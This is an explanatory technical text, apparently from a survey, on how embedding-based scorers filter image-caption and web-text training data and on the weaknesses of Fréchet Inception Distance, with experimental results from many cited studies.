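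A CLIP score also does not measure whether an image is lawful to use. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 points above the next, presumably because they caption their pictures carefully to sell them. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after the researcher David Thiel identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it.

### Translating the captions before scoring them

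The audit could not separate a caption's language from everything else about the pair. To isolate language, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, machine-translated all the captions in a DataComp pool of 128 million pairs into English and kept the images the same. They then scored the pairs again and trained new models on those that passed. Before translation, pairs with English captions made up about a third of the pool but most of the pairs that passed. After translation, most of the pairs that passed had captions originally in other languages. About two thirds of the selected images passed both times.

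| Training data | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the original captions | 31.6% | 35.0% |
| Same images, captions then translated | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Translate first, then filter | 32.9% | 35.9% |
| Keep only captions written in English | 28.3% | 32.7% |
| Combine the first and third sets | 33.6% | 36.1% |

In the second row, translating the captions of images that had already passed made the model slightly worse, so the improvement in the third row must come from the different set of images that passed. Some of those images show things that English captions rarely name, such as the *yalı*, a kind of waterside house in Turkey. Others show ordinary objects, such as stoves, that look different in other parts of the world.

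With ten times as much training, the combined set reached 45.6% on ImageNet, compared with 41.4% for the original captions. This gain is surprising because over half of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States and Britain. On GeoDE, a test that uses photographs of common objects from different parts of the world, accuracy rose in every region, and most in Africa. Translated captions used alone had a less consistent advantage. With the longer training, they only matched the original captions on the 38-test average.

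### Images with their own caption printed on them

Another weakness is that an image–text pair can get a high CLIP score because the caption repeats words shown in the image, as when a book cover has its title as the alt-text. A model can learn to match such pairs by reading, without learning what any object looks like.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion images from the English part of LAION-5B. They found text in 54.6% of the images. In about a third of all the images, the caption repeated at least one word printed in the image, and they call these parrot captions. To measure how much the CLIP score depended on the words, they painted over the text, filling each area in from its surroundings, and rescored the images with the CLIP model LAION had used. The average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When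 they instead painted over areas where text appeared in other images, it fell only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. Images that had no text to begin with averaged 0.322.

It is harder to tell how many of these images are in the dataset because of the filter. Lin and colleagues compared LAION with Conceptual 12M, a set of web images whose makers filtered it with hand-written rules instead of CLIP scores. In LAION, 15.4% of caption words also appeared in the image, compared with 6.2% in Conceptual 12M. This fits the idea that the filter favours parrot captions, but the two datasets also differ in their other rules, and Lin and colleagues did not measure the raw web pages LAION came from.

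Text in images has a much clearer effect on training. CLIP models trained on 12 million random LAION pairs reached 36.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Models trained on 12 million images without text reached 40.9%, and those trained on 12 million images that all contained text reached 12.9%. A smaller experiment tested whether the harm came from the text itself or from its overlap with the caption. Training on images with printed text that did not repeat the caption gave 19.3% accuracy, almost as high as the 20.4% from random images. Training on pairs in which at least 30% of the caption's words appeared in the image gave 3.1%.

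Lin and colleagues then grouped pairs by how far the score fell when they removed the text. Pairs whose score did not fall had an average CLIP score of 0.319, and a model trained on them reached 18.1% on ImageNet. Pairs whose score fell by 0.3 or more averaged 0.376, but a model trained on them reached 0.9%. Lin and colleagues chose these groups by how much the score depended on text, so the result does not hold for web data in general. But it shows that the pairs with the very highest scores can be the least useful, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law described earlier.

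Whether reading text in images is a fault depends on what the model is for. Training BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, on images that contain text raised its accuracy on questions that require reading from 15.4% to 19.1%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs fell from 71.1% to 68.9%.

Models trained on the filtered data learn the same bias. Lin and colleagues printed common words on blank backgrounds and measured the similarity between each image and its word. The similarity averaged 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, an open version trained on the LAION data that OpenAI's CLIP had filtered. A model trained on 107 million LAION pairs without detected text scored 0.163. These scores come from different encoders, so the gap between CLIP and OpenCLIP is only weak evidence that the bias grows with each generation. A model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered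 DataComp pairs scored 0.338, which suggests that models learn to read from ordinary web data even without a filter.

### Masking the text

Deleting every image that contains text would also remove useful images. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) give the example of a photograph of a wine bottle with the word "vintage" on it, captioned "vintage wine". The photograph still shows what a wine bottle looks like. They sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand and found that text was the only thing linking the image to its caption in 20.7% of them. In another 19.1%, both the text and the rest of the image matched the caption.

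Their method, T-MARS, keeps an image if the rest of the picture matches without the words. It works as follows:

1. A text detector finds the areas of the image that contain text. It does not need to read them, which makes it about ten times cheaper than text recognition.
2. The program fills each area with the average colour of the pixels around it.
3. CLIP scores the masked image against the original caption, and the program deletes the lower-scoring half of the pairs.
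4. The new model trains on the original, unmasked versions of the images that remain.

On 64 million pairs from LAION-400M, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5%. LAION had already filtered these pairs by ordinary CLIP score, and deleting half of them with a stricter cutoff on the same score lowered accuracy slightly, to 25.7%.

Among the 500 hand-sorted pairs, T-MARS deleted 95 of the 103 in which only the text in the image matched the caption. It also deleted 76 of the 234 good pairs with no text in the image, and 50 of the 96 in which both text and picture matched, because masking corrects only one of the errors in the CLIP score. Removing the pairs matched only by text still seems worth the loss of some good ones. In a controlled experiment, Maini and colleagues added different kinds of pairs to a small training set and found that pairs matched only by text did about as much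 harm as pairs with the wrong caption. Images with useful visual content helped by similar amounts whether or not they contained text.

Text in the caption can mislead the filter too. *Devil in the Number* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that a caption with the wrong model number for a Samsung phone scored higher than one with the right number, and that a caption with no number scored lowest. The paper also tested deleting numbers and bracketed text from captions before scoring them. On DataComp's smallest pool, this lowered ImageNet accuracy from 5.0% to 4.8% when the top 30% of pairs were kept, and raised it from 4.5% to 4.6% when the top 40% were kept. These differences are too small to show whether the deletion is worthwhile.

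### A better classifier is not always a better filter

All these methods start from an existing CLIP model. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) tested whether more accurate CLIP models select better training data. They filtered the same 128 million pairs with many different CLIP models and trained a new model on each result. A filter's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict the quality of the dataset it selected. One filter worked as well as OpenAI's models, although its accuracy was about 30% lower.

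The cleanliness of the filter's own training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues trained a series of filters on 10 million pairs each, starting with pairs from Conceptual 12M and replacing a growing share with raw web pairs. As that share grew, the filters' accuracy on ImageNet declined gradually, but even a small share of raw pairs was enough to make the datasets they selected only slightly better than unfiltered data. The experiment does not establish why, but a plausible reason is that contrastive training treats every caption as a match for its image, so bad pairs teach the encoder to give bad pairs high scores. Classification accuracy can suffer less because it only requires the right category to score above the others.

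A filter trained entirely on public captioned datasets, which Nguyen and colleagues used for their translation experiment, slightly outperformed OpenAI's CLIP. Fang and colleagues trained their strongest filter on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet and two standard sets of captioned photographs. They used it to select the top 15% of DataComp's largest pool, producing a dataset called DFN-2B. A model trained on DFN-2B reached 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for one trained on DataComp-1B.

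DataComp fixes everything except the data, so results from different research groups are directly comparable. On the pool of 128 million pairs, they were as follows:

| Filter | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| LAION's rule: English, score above 0.28 | 23.0% | 29.2% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Public filter of Fang and colleagues | 30.7% | 34.9% |
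| T-MARS | 33.0% | 36.1% |
| Strongest filter of Fang and colleagues | 37.1% | 37.3% |

The last filter leads T-MARS by 4.1 points on ImageNet but by only 1.2 on the average. Fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet probably explains much of that difference. In another comparison on the 12.8-billion-pair pool, Fang and colleagues trained a smaller model on data the filter selected before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the filter raised the model's ImageNet accuracy from 72.9% to 76.2%, while the average of the 38 tests fell from 61.2% to 60.9%. At a smaller scale, it raised the average by one point and ImageNet accuracy by more than five. Anyone who chose between these filters on ImageNet accuracy alone would overestimate how much better the data had become. Fang and colleagues call the match between image and text a weak proxy for dataset quality, and write that nobody yet knows how to optimise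 for quality directly.

### Filtering without an encoder, and current practice

OpenAI could not use CLIP to select the data for the first CLIP model. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes how OpenAI searched the web for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The later MetaCLIP dataset reconstructs this procedure, which does not use an encoder to score how well images and text match. In a comparison by Fang and colleagues, a large model trained on MetaCLIP reached 80.5% on ImageNet, and one with the same architecture trained on pairs selected by their own filter reached 83.4%. The models also differed in image resolution and other ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to the filters alone.

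The older filtered collections are still widely used. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes the LAION datasets as the most common choice for people training their own CLIP model. It lists language identification, used to keep captions in a target language, as a typical cleaning step. Keeping only English captions was the least successful option in the translation experiment. Much less is known about commercial systems, because their developers rarely publish how they filter their data.

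## Selecting text for language models with embedding-based scorers

A CLIP score compares an image with its caption. A web page intended for training a language model has no counterpart to compare it with, so developers usually train a scorer on examples, either pages that a large language model has rated or texts that they consider good. An encoder turns each page into an embedding, and a small trained layer turns the embedding into a score. Most developers freeze the encoder and train only the small layer, so they can compute the embeddings once and reuse them for any number of scorers.

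### How FineWeb-Edu rates a page

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the best-known case, FineWeb-Edu, which was selected from FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English web text. The researchers first had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model, score 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They prompted it to focus on primary- and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of scientific papers.

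Running so large a model over all of FineWeb would be very expensive, so the researchers fitted a linear regression to 410,000 of the ratings:

s = w · f(x) + b.

Here f(x) is the page's embedding from Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, an encoder built for text search. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and training produced w = (2, 3) and b = −0.5. A page with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) would score 1.2 + 2.4 − 0.5 = 3.1, which rounds to 3, and a page with the embedding (1, 0) would score 1.5, which rounds to 2. With a threshold of 3, the program would keep the first page and drop the second.

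Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours. The threshold of 3 kept 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the dataset. The researchers chose 3 because it gave the best compromise between results on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and results on other benchmarks. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many.

A model with 1.71 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The same model trained on FineWeb scored 33% and 46%. Developers still use FineWeb-Edu, for example in the language model that *EngGPT2* (2026) describes.

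### Errors in the labels and errors in the encoder

Let v be a page's real value for training, l the language model's label and s the final score. The total error is then

s − v = (l − v) + (s − l).

Here l − v is the labelling error, and s − l is the imitation error. The FineWeb researchers tested their regressor on 50,000 held-out pages and got an F1 of 82% at the threshold of 3. They treated Llama's labels as the truth, so the F1 reflects only the imitation error. If the regressor wrongly keeps as many pages as it wrongly drops, 18% of the pages it keeps have a label below 3, and it drops 18% of the pages with a label of 3 or more.

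The encoder causes part of the imitation error. If a physics page and a copy with one wrong number have nearly the same embedding, they get nearly the same score, even if Llama would rate them differently. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also accepts at most 512 tokens, so *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) scored longer texts in chunks and averaged the results. A page with one chunk of good explanation that scores 4 and three chunks of reader comments that each score 1 would average 1.75 and fail.

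Freezing the encoder probably makes a scorer less accurate. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) trained a classifier to sort single lines of web text into nine categories, and in preliminary tests, fine-tuning the whole encoder worked better than training only the added layer. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which adapted the FineWeb-Edu recipe to Portuguese, also fine-tuned its encoders.

The labelling error is harder to measure, because nobody knows a page's real value in advance. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a DataComp-style benchmark for text datasets, compared several filters with human judgment. Sixteen students and professors in AI marked 499 pages as good or bad for training a language model, and three people judged each page. Their average agreement was only 71%. The researchers then calculated how often each filter ranked a page marked good above one marked bad, where guessing would give 50%.

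AskLLM, which scores a page's suitability by prompting a language model and uses no encoder, reached about 82%. The best and worst of the simple word-based classifiers both reached about 73%. But models trained on AskLLM's selection scored about 28.5 on the benchmark's main measure, while models trained on selections from several word-based classifiers scored above 31. A scorer that matched human judgment perfectly might therefore still choose poor training data. The researchers suspect that people would choose too uniform a collection, but did not test this.

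### Why a word-based classifier won

*DataComp-LM* also compared its filters by training a 1-billion-parameter model on the text each one selected. The main measure, CORE, averages scores on 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 matches random guessing and 100 means every answer is right.

| Filter | CORE |
|---|---|
| None beyond rules and ordinary deduplication | 27.5 |
| Top 20% by PageRank (how central a site is in the web's links) | 26.1 |
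| SemDeDup | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on BGE embeddings | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | 28.6 |
| Perplexity (how predictable a small language model finds the text) | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits (how confident that model is) | 29.2 |
| fastText | 30.2 |

SemDeDup and the BGE classifier, the two methods based on a pretrained encoder, gave slightly worse results than the unfiltered data. The researchers could not properly examine how much results varied between repeated runs, so these small deficits may be noise, but neither method showed a gain. fastText, which performed best, is a small classifier that runs on ordinary processors. It learns a vector for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages them over the page, and applies a linear layer to the average. Its positive examples were 100,000 texts from a collection of instructions with answers and 100,000 from a Reddit forum for simple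 explanations. Its negative examples were random web pages.

The choice of examples probably explains much of the result. In a test with 7-billion-parameter models, fastText scored 41.0 with these examples, 37.5 with a mixture of Wikipedia, books and other web pages, and 35.7 with Wikipedia alone. That 5.3-point range is wider than the 3-point gap between fastText and the BGE classifier, although the two tests used models of different sizes. Better examples might therefore have helped the BGE classifier too.

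Another likely reason is that fastText learns its vectors for this one distinction, whereas BGE was trained for text search. In search, a page about photosynthesis should match a question about photosynthesis whether it explains the subject well or badly. BGE's embeddings may therefore barely capture the difference between explaining a subject and merely mentioning it, while fastText can directly use words such as "because" and "for example". *DataComp-LM* did not test this explanation. The researchers suspected that the choice of encoder mattered a lot for SemDeDup, but trying others was too expensive. They also ran SemDeDup on data that had already been deduplicated, which left less to remove.

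*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), which argues for a rival method, examined pages that the winning fastText classifier had scored oddly. It concluded that the classifier may have learned to treat news articles and other texts without a question-and-answer form as low quality. Most of the benchmark tasks are questions with answers, so this mistake would hardly lower the benchmark scores.

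The FineWeb-Edu and *DataComp-LM* classifiers also differ in which pages they rate as good. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) applied both to the same web crawl and listed the 1,000 domains that supplied the most high-quality pages under each classifier. Only 368 domains were on both lists. How the datasets built with the two classifiers compare depends on how the test is scored. *DataComp-LM* found that 7-billion-parameter models trained on them did about equally well on MMLU when the evaluation compared the probabilities of whole answers. When it compared only the answer letters, the model trained on the *DataComp-LM* data led by almost 10 points.

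Some later pipelines combine embeddings with fastText. *FLUX* (2026) uses a method called BETR, which scores each page by how similar its embedding is to that of the closest example in a set of benchmarks. A fastText classifier then learns to reproduce the resulting ranking and scores the whole crawl. In *Blu-WERP* (2025), BETR led to an average benchmark score of 53.8%, compared with 51.4% for the original fastText recipe. Part of that gain may arise only because BETR selects pages that resemble the tests, as with the ImageNet clusters in DataComp.

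### Scoring pages in other languages

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, extended this kind of filtering to 20 languages and released the result as FineWeb2-HQ. They embedded the first 512 tokens of each page with XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder trained on 100 languages, and trained a separate small network for each language to tell good examples from random web pages. With as little as 15% of the training tokens, their models matched the MMLU score of models trained on the unfiltered data. But the good examples included MMLU questions, so the filter favored pages that resembled the test. Messmer and colleagues separately examined the risk of leaking test questions.

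Many languages have too few good examples to train a scorer of their own. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues tested whether a scorer trained on some languages works on others in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026). A scorer trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages much as the French scorer did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A language model trained on the French pages the Nordic scorer selected had slightly higher average accuracy than one trained on the French scorer's selection.

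Oddly, a scorer trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan reached a correlation of only 0.71. Turki and colleagues suggest that grammar specific to those languages interfered. But that scorer also learned from a different, larger collection of good examples, which could explain the drop equally well. Turki and colleagues also cannot tell whether the scorers detect quality or only formatting that the good examples share across languages, such as the layout of Wikipedia text. XLM-RoBERTa's training data contains a lot of French, so this experiment provides little evidence about rare languages.

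In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict each score from the embedding of the original page. Most of their tests used mmBERT, an encoder that covers more than 1,800 combinations of language and script. Language models trained on the selected pages did about as well as models trained on pages chosen by the best earlier multilingual filter.

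Sabolčec and colleagues tested the scorer on languages absent from its training by comparing its scores for ordinary web pages and for encyclopedia-style texts written by a language model. The scorer still separated the two kinds of text, including in Basque, which has no known relatives. But its scores were lower overall than when the language was included in its training. The test is fairly easy, since the machine-written texts differ from web pages in style as well as quality.

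For languages outside the 100 most common in the data, the scores correlated positively with the ratings of three language models in all but two combinations of language and model. But those models may handle such languages poorly themselves, and there are too few benchmarks to check the rankings by training a model on the selected pages. The evidence therefore supports using the scores to rank pages roughly within each language, but not comparing scores between languages.

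Sabolčec and colleagues keep the top 10% of pages in each language, which avoids comparing scores across languages. A fixed threshold can keep a very different share. With a multilingual version of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, *DAiSy* (2026) found that only 1.56% of documents in six major languages, including French and Chinese, scored 3 or more. This figure alone doesn't show whether pages in those languages are less educational than English ones or the scorer rates them too low.

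A scorer built for one language can outperform a multilingual one. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) compared its Romanian scorer with JQL, a multilingual scorer that also uses small layers trained on frozen embeddings. Llama 2 7B performed better after further training on data selected by either scorer than on unfiltered data, and the Romanian scorer's data gave the best results overall.

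### Measuring diversity with embeddings

Keeping only the highest-scoring pages can leave a collection that is good page by page but repetitive as a whole. The Vendi score measures this by estimating how many distinct items a set contains. For n items, it starts from an n × n table K of their pairwise similarities, with 1s on the diagonal. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which add up to 1, then

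Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing. The score is 1 if all the items are identical and n if they have nothing in common.

Take a page on income tax in Ohio, the same page for Texas, and a soup recipe. Three imaginary encoders give these results:

| Encoder | Cosine between the tax pages | Cosine of each with the recipe | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
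| A | 1 | 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.89 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 2.75 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.85, 0.12, 0.03 | 1.67 |

Encoder A doesn't distinguish between the states, so its Vendi score for the set is below two effective items. B and C both place the tax pages closest together, but C gives every pair a high cosine similarity, as some real encoders do, so its score is lower than B's by more than one item. A Vendi score is therefore informative only when compared with another score from the same encoder.

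There is little direct evidence that embedding diversity predicts how well a trained model will perform. To build the CuraWeb corpus, Li and colleagues grouped pages into about 49,000 clusters by embedding and gave each page a diversity score, which was higher for pages in loose clusters far from the others. They then sampled pages using a score weighted 60% on quality and 40% on diversity. Models trained on this sample did better than models trained on a uniform sample, but the two samples differed in quality as well as diversity. *DataComp-LM* isolated diversity better by testing SemDeDup, which removes pages whose embeddings are close together, and found no gain.

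Li and colleagues also compared five corpora by training 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of each. In this comparison, they measured variety by the entropy of each corpus's topics rather than by a Vendi score. A classifier trained on labels from GPT-4o assigned the topics and rated the quality of the pages.

| Corpus | Topic entropy (bits) | Rated quality | Average of 10 benchmarks |
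|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC | 4.38 | 0.392 | 45.7% |
| *DataComp-LM* | 4.31 | 0.448 | 46.3% |
| CuraWeb | 4.30 | 0.521 | 48.1% |
| Dolma 3 | 4.09 | 0.457 | 45.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.73 | 0.610 | 44.3% |

FineWeb-Edu had the highest rated quality and the lowest benchmark average, which would make sense if strict selection on a single score removes too much variety. But the most varied corpus didn't have the highest average, and the five corpora differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show whether lost variety was the cause.

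### What the filters remove

A corpus with about 13 equally common topics would have an entropy of 3.73 bits. Unfiltered Common Crawl has the entropy of a corpus with about 22 equally common topics, out of 26 in the classification. Li and colleagues found that the three largest topics made up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu, compared with 26.5% of CuraWeb. In their own audit, the FineWeb researchers clustered 50,000 pages from each dataset by embedding and found that the filter strongly favoured education, history, culture and politics. It reduced the share of business, finance and law, of entertainment, and of travel and property.

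The filter also affects which kinds of English remain. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 training corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, in which "He be driving" means that he drives habitually. They found it in about 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb documents and in 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtieth of that share. In the FineWeb researchers' tests, a model trained on FineWeb predicted tweets in African American Language better than one trained on FineWeb-Edu, while the FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia and academic papers.

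Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters on web texts in African American Language and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. The 16 included language, toxicity and quality filters, and not all of them use embeddings, so the result isn't specific to embedding-based scorers.

The counts are also uncertain. The software that identified the dialect was developed on tweets. When native speakers checked samples it had flagged in another corpus, they found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the texts, depending on the software's confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. The audit also doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the encoder. A language model rating text as school-level teaching material would give low ratings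 to most tweets and song lyrics in any dialect. Isolating the encoder's effect would require scoring the same lesson written in both varieties.

Evidence on regions is more reassuring, though limited. On a test of cultural knowledge, Sabolčec and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model averaged 61.6% with their filter and 61.4% with the earlier multilingual one. With their filter, the score for China rose from 54% to 58%, but the score for Japan fell from 79% to 72%. When they trained the scorer on English pages alone, the average fell to 59.3%.

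## Fréchet Inception Distance and the ImageNet classifier inside it

CLIP scores and text-quality scorers rate examples one at a time, so an image generator that produced the same perfect photograph every time would pass. Developers therefore compare a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones, usually by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) still describes FID as the de facto metric for image generation.

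### Computing FID

A program resizes every image to 299 × 299 pixels and passes it through Inception-v3. Near its end, the network produces 2,048 feature maps, each an 8 × 8 grid of numbers that correspond to regions of the image. The network then averages each grid, and the 2,048 averages are the image's embedding. Averaging removes most of the information about where in the image a feature occurred.

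The program then summarises each set with two quantities. The mean μ lists the average value of each feature. The covariance matrix Σ is a 2,048 × 2,048 table of how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features varies together. With 1 for the real set and 2 for the generated set,

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The first term is the squared distance between the means. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ means a matrix square root. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 means the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

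With a single feature, Σ is just the variance. Suppose the real values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated values have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Then

FID = (0 − 1)² + 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1 + 1 = 2.

The shift in the mean contributes 1, and the wider spread contributes the other 1.

If both sets follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions), FID is also the smallest average squared distance that values can move to turn one set into the other. In the example, this minimum is reached by moving each real value x to 1 + 2x. Each value then moves by 1 + x, and the average of (1 + x)² is 2, which matches the formula. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) traces the name to Maurice Fréchet's 1957 work on distances between probability distributions, and describes FID as a convenient Gaussian stand-in for such a distance.

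With more than one feature, the covariance also captures how features vary together. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets, but are uncorrelated in the real images and have a correlation of 0.6 in the generated ones. FID is then about 0.21, entirely because of the difference in correlation.

### Errors from the Gaussian summary

An FID score can mislead if the encoder doesn't capture a difference, if the mean and covariance don't capture it, or if the sample is too small. *AdvFD* (2026), a paper on training image generators, lists the same three limitations.

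FID compares only the mean and covariance of the features, so it can be 0 for two different distributions. If half the values of a feature are −1 and half are +1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A bell curve can have the same mean and standard deviation, so the FID between the two is 0, although most of the bell curve's values lie where the first set has none. *FLD+* (Jeevan, Nixon and Sethi, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a single Gaussian and a mixture of four Gaussians with the same overall mean and covariance have an FID of 0.

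It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) notes that real image features are often skewed or have several peaks. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replies that showing the features aren't Gaussian doesn't by itself discredit FID, because the formula also holds for a wider family of distributions with elliptical contours. That is true, but a distribution with several separate clusters is outside that family too.

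### Errors from a finite sample

The covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and developers usually estimate it from 50,000 images. Two samples from the same source differ a little by chance, and these differences push FID up. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the FID of a StyleGAN2 face generator fell from 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images to 8.31 with 10,000 of each and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. Repeated measurements varied by only about 0.05, so this upward error is easy to overlook.

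In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that for Gaussian data with d features and n samples, the bias of the usual estimate can be as large as a constant times d²/n, while the random variation is much smaller. Repeating the estimate therefore doesn't reveal the bias. Doubling the number of features can quadruple the bias, and doubling the sample roughly halves it. Equal sample sizes don't guarantee a fair comparison, because the bias differs between generators. Chen and colleagues cite an example with 2,048 features in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

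Since the bias shrinks roughly as 1/n, one can estimate and subtract it. Suppose the measured score with n images is F + a/n, where F is the score for an unlimited sample. Fitting this to the StyleGAN2 scores at 10,000 and 50,000 images gives F ≈ 4.5 and predicts about 12.1 at 5,000 images, fairly close to the measured 11.65. An existing correction, FID∞, uses this principle. Chen and colleagues also cancel the next term, in 1/n². On ImageNet generators, their version with 10,000 images matched the accuracy of FID∞ with 50,000.

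### Resizing and compression

The steps before the encoder are also part of the instrument. A correct program for shrinking images first blurs them with a filter that widens as the image is shrunk further. Without enough blur, fine patterns such as hair turn into jagged artefacts, an effect called aliasing. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found that two common FID programs, one for PyTorch and one for TensorFlow, used a filter of fixed width however much they shrank the image.

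Parmar and colleagues resized one set of face photographs with a correct method and again with PyTorch's, then computed the FID between the two copies. It should have been close to 0 but was 4.36. With correct resizing, StyleGAN2's faces scored 2.98 against the same photographs, so by this measure the generated faces were closer to the photographs than the PyTorch-resized copies were. Such a mismatch in resizing can easily occur in practice, because developers often download precomputed statistics for the real images and process only their generated ones. When the researchers resized only the generated faces with PyTorch's method, the FID rose from 2.98 to 7.45.

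JPEG compression has similar effects. Face photographs saved at a common default quality look the same as the originals, but their FID against the uncompressed versions was about 21, while recent generators on that dataset typically differed by less than 1 point. Compression can also be used to improve a score. The FID of a generator trained on church photographs stored as JPEGs improved from 4.00 to 3.48 when its losslessly saved output was lightly compressed, because the compressed output had more of the JPEG artefacts found in the training photographs.

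FID scores depend even on which version of the classifier is used. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got an FID of 5.30 for StyleGAN2's faces with TensorFlow's version of Inception-v3 and 3.69 with PyTorch's. FID scores are comparable only if they come from the same processing steps, network weights and sample sizes. Parmar and colleagues released a program, Clean-FID, to standardize the processing steps.

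### Which parts of an image affect the score

A larger sample and correct resizing don't help with differences that the encoder misses. One explanation for what Inception-v3 misses is that its features follow the ImageNet categories. The network computes its score for each category from these features in a single linear step (plus a constant). *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* gives a broader explanation, arguing that networks trained for recognition learn to ignore texture and sharpness, which people notice. The JPEG result suggests that this is too simple, since Inception-v3 reacts strongly to fine detail that people barely see.

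Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this by mapping which regions of an image most affect FID. FID applies only to sets of images, so they computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and calculated how sensitive FID was to each cell of the new image's feature maps. They then weighted each map by its average squared sensitivity and summed the maps to make a heatmap.

In generated faces, the most influential regions were usually outside the face, as Stein and colleagues also found. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so Inception-v3 labels these pictures "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard", and the bright parts of the heatmap were mostly where the labelled object would be. In pictures of cats, which do have ImageNet categories, the heatmaps were centred on the animal much more often, although background objects such as a washbasin still had some influence.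 As a check, the researchers added noise to the half of the pixels that the heatmap marked as important, which raised FID more than adding the same noise to the other half.

### Lowering FID without changing any image

If FID depends heavily on these labels, a set of generated faces with the right proportions of seat belt and bow tie labels should score better, whatever the faces look like. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first matched only each image's most likely label. They counted how many of 50,000 real photographs fell into each ImageNet category, then drew generated images until each category had as many generated images as real ones, discarding any surplus. FID fell by 8% to 11% on five datasets.

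They then matched all the features at once. They gave each of 250,000 generated images (fewer for the dogs) a weight and adjusted the weights to minimise the FID of the weighted set. They used these weights as probabilities when drawing the final images. The procedure changed only how often each image was drawn, not the generator or the images themselves.

The researchers also computed Fréchet distances with three other encoders to see whether the selected sets were really better. These were ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier; SwAV, trained on ImageNet images without their labels; and CLIP, trained on images with captions.

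| Images | FID, random draw | FID, weighted draw | Change in FID | Change with ResNet-50 | Change with SwAV | Change with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% | −37.0% | −12.7% | −4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63.0% | −41.8% | −9.4% | −10.7% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −62.7% | −33.1% | −10.0% | −5.4% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72.3% | −38.5% | −16.7% | −11.1% |
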